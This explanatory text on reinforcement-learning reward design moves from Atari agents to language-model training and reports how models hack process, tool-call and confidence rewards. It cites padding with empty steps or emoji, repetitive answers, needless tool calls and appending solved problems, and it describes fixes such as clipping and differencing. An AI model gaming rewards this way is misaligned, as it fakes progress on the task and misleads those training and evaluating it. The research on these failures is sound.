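All the successful agents in Kangaroo had help from people who knew where the kangaroo should go. The reward for the guided SCoBots specified the direction of travel on each floor. H²RL had a climbing option trained to reach chosen positions. NEXUS used a language model to interpret a manual, and researchers corrected the result.

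In the H²RL comparisons, PPO given only object positions stayed on the bottom floor. An agent with a neural controller, apparently using the same hand-made options, reached the third floor no more often. Adding the rules got the kangaroo to the second floor in every run and the third in 30%, so the rules seem to have been decisive in getting the agent away from the monkeys. With the rules and options alone, however, the agent scored only 2,238, and most of the later gain came from ordinary learning on the game's points.

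In NEXUS, how the agent used the knowledge also mattered. Emunds and colleagues gave a flat PQN agent the same skill rewards in several combinations. In one, the rules that normally choose a skill instead chose which reward the agent received at each step. The flat agents learned some individual skills but failed to coordinate them, and scored much lower. This may be because a flat agent plans for all its future rewards together. It could benefit from staying near an enemy to keep the combat reward available, while a separate climbing skill would gain nothing by doing so.

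Learning to choose among skills helped as well. When the researchers made the mixed controller choose randomly among the permitted skills, performance fell in both games, especially Seaquest. The trained controller surfaced in only 7% of steps, but 70% of the times the rules allowed it.

Agents with more detailed knowledge often did better. BlendRL, which has hand-written rules for individual actions, collected more divers in Seaquest and got further in Kangaroo than any version of NEXUS. Emunds and colleagues attribute much of BlendRL's success in the simplified games to this hard-coded logic. But NUDGE, which relies on 16 such rules in Seaquest, scored only 47 points there, compared with 2,229 for NEXUS with four simple rules and trained skills.

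A simpler form of help might also work. A designer could train PPO with a reward for climbing until it reliably reached the joey, then remove that reward and continue training on the game score. If the agent kept climbing and scored near 130,000, the logic-based controller and most of the hand-made options would be unnecessary in Kangaroo. None of these studies reports that experiment, and the H²RL paper includes no comparison with an agent that has a novelty bonus and no knowledge of the route.

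## Step-by-step rewards in language-model training

People who train language models with reinforcement learning must also decide whether to reward only the final result or the steps leading up to it. Rewarding steps can help a model learn, but if every step earns a reward, the model can increase its total by writing steps it doesn't need.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward depends only on the final result. For example, a program might compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run the language model's code on a set of tests. A process reward model is a separate neural network that scores each step of the language model's reasoning.

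Several of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs no value network. The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward R with those of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

If four of 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, a correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. Every part of an answer gets the same advantage, so an outcome reward doesn't solve the credit assignment problem. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

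A process reward model can separate good steps from bad ones and reward partial progress when no answer is right. Training one requires a label for each step, and Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) generated these labels automatically in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They had a language model complete the solution eight times from each step and counted the step as correct if at least one completion reached the right answer.

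Under this rule, an empty step such as "Understand pattern" can count as correct because the model can still solve the problem afterwards. Rewarding each such step treats a means as an end, which is the error Marklund and colleagues describe.

### How adding up step scores rewards padding

Gao and colleagues gave step scores a weight of 1 and a correct answer a weight of 5, so six trivial steps that score 0.95 each earn more than a correct answer. A model that solves a problem in four steps scoring 0.9 each earns 3.6 points for the steps and 5 for the answer, or 8.6 in total. If it instead writes 20 of the trivial steps and gives a wrong answer, it earns 19.

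This happened when Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model by current standards, on maths problems. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Find known numbers" and "Plug numbers into formula" without doing either. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji. Each of these scored only 0.1 to 0.2 but still added to the total, which reached 146.42.

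Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score r and caps the result at zero:

$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

Under this scheme, a good step earns nothing and a bad step loses points, so extra steps can't raise the total. Unlike the reward clipping used in Atari, it leaves no positive step reward for the model to collect in a loop.

Differencing subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. In a solution with K steps, the last step gets no score and the one before it keeps its full score. The rewards from step k onwards then add up to

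$$(r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \dots + r_{K-1} = r_k$$

Differencing the step scores makes the later ones cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so step k is credited with its own score plus the reward for the final answer, however many steps follow. But the total still depends on the first step's score, so differencing doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

The next table applies both fixes to the example, with a threshold of 0.9.

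| Solution | Scores added up | Clipped | Differenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 useful steps, correct answer | 8.6 | 5 | 5.9 |
| 4 useful and 20 trivial steps, correct answer | 27.6 | 5 | 5.9 |
| 20 trivial steps, wrong answer | 19 | 0 | 0.95 |

Differencing leaves the model a small incentive to keep writing high-scoring steps instead of finishing, because the last step gets no score. But this incentive never exceeds one step's score, and training remained stable in the experiments.

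| Reward during training | Accuracy on the MATH benchmark |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer and added-up step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answer and clipped scores | 30.30% |
| Correct answer and differenced scores | 30.68% |
| Correct answer and both fixes | 31.44% |

The fixes prevented the damage but improved results only slightly over the outcome reward alone. Across six models, using both fixes gave better results in five cases, always by less than one percentage point. Two common precautions, a fixed penalty per step and dividing the scores by the number of steps, were less reliable. In tests on artificially padded solutions, either could still favour repetition.

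### Judging a solution by its worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) values a solution by its lowest-scoring step instead of the sum of its step scores, because one wrong step can ruin a proof however good the others are. The lowest-scoring step and every step before it get that score as their credit, and later steps get zero.

Suppose a model writes two steps of general thinking that score 0.9 each, followed by two wrong calculations that score −0.5 and −0.3. Adding up the scores from each step onwards gives credits of 1.0, 0.1, −0.8 and −0.3. Training therefore encourages the thinking and discourages the attempt to solve the problem. Under the minimum rule, the credits are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.

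Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in training. When step scores were added up, their models learned to produce reasoning without solving anything, and training collapsed after 25 training steps. With the minimum rule, a model trained only on process scores matched one trained on correct answers in about 30% as many training steps.

But the process scores still failed after about 270 training steps, when the model began to give irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step without information about what follows, so it gave these replies high scores. A reply with only one step, scored highly, also has a high minimum score. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average score on five maths benchmarks to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from AMC23, where accuracy rose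 from 60% to 82.5%.

Checking answers doesn't stop every kind of repetition. In another run that used known answers and doubled the process rewards, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that passed the check because they still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a decision to avoid process reward models in large-scale training. It gives three reasons:

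- it is hard to define a step in general reasoning
- it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct
- models learn to exploit the scores, and retraining the reward model to stop them is costly

DeepSeek instead rewarded correct answers and the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. According to the report, process reward models are still useful for choosing among finished answers, where the model isn't being trained to raise its score. DeepSeek also used learned rewards for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second round of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

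### Rewards for tool calls and turns

Language-model agents work in turns, in which they call a tool such as a search engine or database, read the result and decide what to do next. A designer can reward each useful call, but this raises the same problem as rewarding each reasoning step.

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, compared several such rewards for an agent that answers chemistry questions. The questions need 3.15 tool calls on average, and the agent has up to 16 turns. Some rewards measured only recall, the share of the necessary calls that the agent made. If a question needs three calls, an agent that makes those three and 13 useless ones still gets the full reward. Dariani and colleagues list excessive tool calls and failure to finish among the problems their reward designs caused.

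Their alternative, the F1 score, also accounts for precision, the share of the agent's calls that were necessary. In this example, adding the 13 useless calls lowers the F1 score from 1 to 0.32.

A bonus for tool calls can also fail without causing a loop. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained airline customer-service agents. One version earned 0.3 points for each call that only looked up information, plus rewards for other actions. Trained this way, the larger of two models completed 54% of test tasks, down from 58% before training. It completed 68% when trained on task success alone.

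Lookups were equally common in successful and failed conversations, so rewarding them gave the agent little guidance. In failed conversations, the penalty for failing outweighed the bonus, so training discouraged even necessary lookups. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the 14-point gap to a difference in learning rate, leaving about four points attributable to the rewards. When they stopped rewarding lookups and penalised wrong changes to the database, success rose to 69.5%, only three more successes in 200 test runs than the outcome-only agent achieved.

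Other researchers limit what an agent can gain from tool calls. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) describes a bonus of 0.1 per turn with a valid tool call, capped at 1 point, alongside 1 point for success and −1 for failure. An agent that fails after ten such turns therefore gets 0, which is still less than the 1 point for succeeding without any. *MUA-RL* (2025) rewards only full completion of the task. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) penalises unnecessary calls rather than rewarding necessary ones, because such a reward might encourage the agent to make too many.

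*Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes another problem, tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns high rewards for correct answers and well-formed tool calls, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return.

The best evidence for step rewards comes from Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*. They trained an agent to search Wikipedia in one turn and answer in the next. With only outcome rewards, the agent stopped using the search tool and got no answers right. When they added rewards for good searches but combined all rewards into one total, it answered 33% of questions correctly. Crediting each turn separately raised this to 50%.

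In a longer search task with up to four turns, the gain was much smaller. The agent trained with turn rewards averaged 44.7% across seven sets of questions, compared with 43.2% for the agent trained with outcome rewards alone. The low turn limit may help explain why rewarding each turn was safe, since it gave the agent few chances to repeat a rewarded action.

How the agent learns from the rewards also matters. When Wei and colleagues split each conversation into separate training examples, one per turn, average accuracy with turn rewards fell to 29.3%. These agents often earned high rewards for individual turns but gave poor final answers.

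Training on whole conversations doesn't fix a faulty reward either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a model trained on conversations with a simulated patient. It still exploited the learned reward in some of the same ways as a model trained on single replies, such as by asking several questions at once.

### Rewards for confidence

A language model can also earn an intrinsic reward based on its own confidence, which requires neither known answers nor a process reward model. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced such a method, Intuitor. At each position in an answer, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The reward measures how far these probabilities p are from a uniform distribution U, averaged over the n tokens of the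 answer:

$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_i)$$

KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With only two possible tokens, a 50–50 prediction scores 0, a 90–10 prediction scores 0.51 and a 99–1 prediction scores 1.61. The score is the same whether the favoured token is right or wrong, so the method relies on models being more confident when they are correct.

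Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on maths problems and compared Intuitor with ordinary training on correct answers.

| Benchmark | Before training | Rewarded for correct answers | Rewarded for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (maths) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| CRUXEval-O (code) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |

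Rewarding a model for its confidence worked nearly as well as rewarding it for matching known answers in maths, and better in code. But when a fixed copy of the original model calculated the confidence scores, the model being trained learned to exploit them. After about 100 updates, it began to end its answers with a second problem that it had already solved. This raised its average confidence, and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the current model calculated the scores, so that the scoring changed as the model learned.

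Later work suggests that updating the scores only delays the problem. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that confidence rewards help base models early in training but do little for models that have already learned to follow instructions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared five such rewards and concluded that they eventually fail however carefully researchers tune them. Self-certainty was among the slowest to degrade. The others failed in ways that follow from their formulas:

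- A reward for the probability of the whole answer favours short answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens together have a probability of 35%, but 100 tokens have only 0.003%.
- A reward for low average uncertainty favours repetition, because the model can predict repeated text with high confidence.

A confidence reward can grow as an agent repeats itself, whereas the novelty bonuses used in Atari games shrink. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that optimising confidence can make it a less reliable sign of correctness. It also describes other methods that use confidence to guide training but still reward verified answers.

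### Separate policies for planning and acting

Some researchers divide long language-model tasks between two levels, as h-DQN does in Atari. In *Divide and Conquer* (2025), a high-level policy writes a subtask, such as fetching an object, and a low-level policy carries it out. The low-level policy learns from whether it completed the subtask. The high-level policy learns from the task's reward, added up over several steps, so it could still learn to exploit a reward loop in the task.

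*HiPER* (2026) puts both levels in a single language model, which proposes a subgoal and then acts on it. The method grew out of the observation that when ordinary agents succeeded at long tasks, they tended to follow a series of subgoals, even though nobody had trained them to. Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, use two levels partly to save memory. Each policy works from a short summary of progress instead of rereading the whole history.

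Hierarchy can also guide credit assignment. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes two methods that do this. ArCHer estimates the value of whole messages while training the choice of individual tokens. HICRA concentrates training on the parts of an answer that plan what to do next, building on evidence that models improve first at routine steps and then at strategy.

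### Where the comparison with arcade agents holds

A model that writes trivial steps to collect process scores is in a reward loop much like the kangaroo's. Gao and colleagues add up the step scores without a discount, and the model stops receiving reward once it finishes its answer. The model is therefore rewarded only once for a correct answer, and a long enough loop of trivial steps gives more total reward, as in the earlier comparison of loops and goals. The problem is the reward itself, so better exploration would only help the model find the loop sooner.

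A language model can write 20 useless steps and still answer correctly if it has room left, so padding interferes less with answering than punching does with climbing, since the kangaroo can't do both at once. Unlike the fixed points in an Atari game, process scores come from a network that can make mistakes, so a model may find rewards that nobody intended, such as points for an emoji.

The largest difference is what the agent knows at the start. In the earlier calculation, an agent pressing joystick buttons at random needed trillions of attempts to find a ten-step sequence. DeepSeek's model could already solve 15.6% of the AIME problems before reinforcement learning. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a question has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. It can therefore start learning from an outcome reward almost at once, and has less need for the step rewards that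 create loops.

Models can still fail despite this knowledge. The search agent that Wei and colleagues trained on outcomes alone started with about 5% of its answers correct and ended with none correct. Çağatan and Zhao's smaller models learned to drown quickly even though they could read a description of the game.

A model that starts with broad knowledge may also need to learn different things. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that most of the gains came from carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, not from consistently better individual actions. A reward that scores each action separately could miss much of that improvement. The gains also shrank, and sometimes reversed, when the agent had fewer turns to complete its task.
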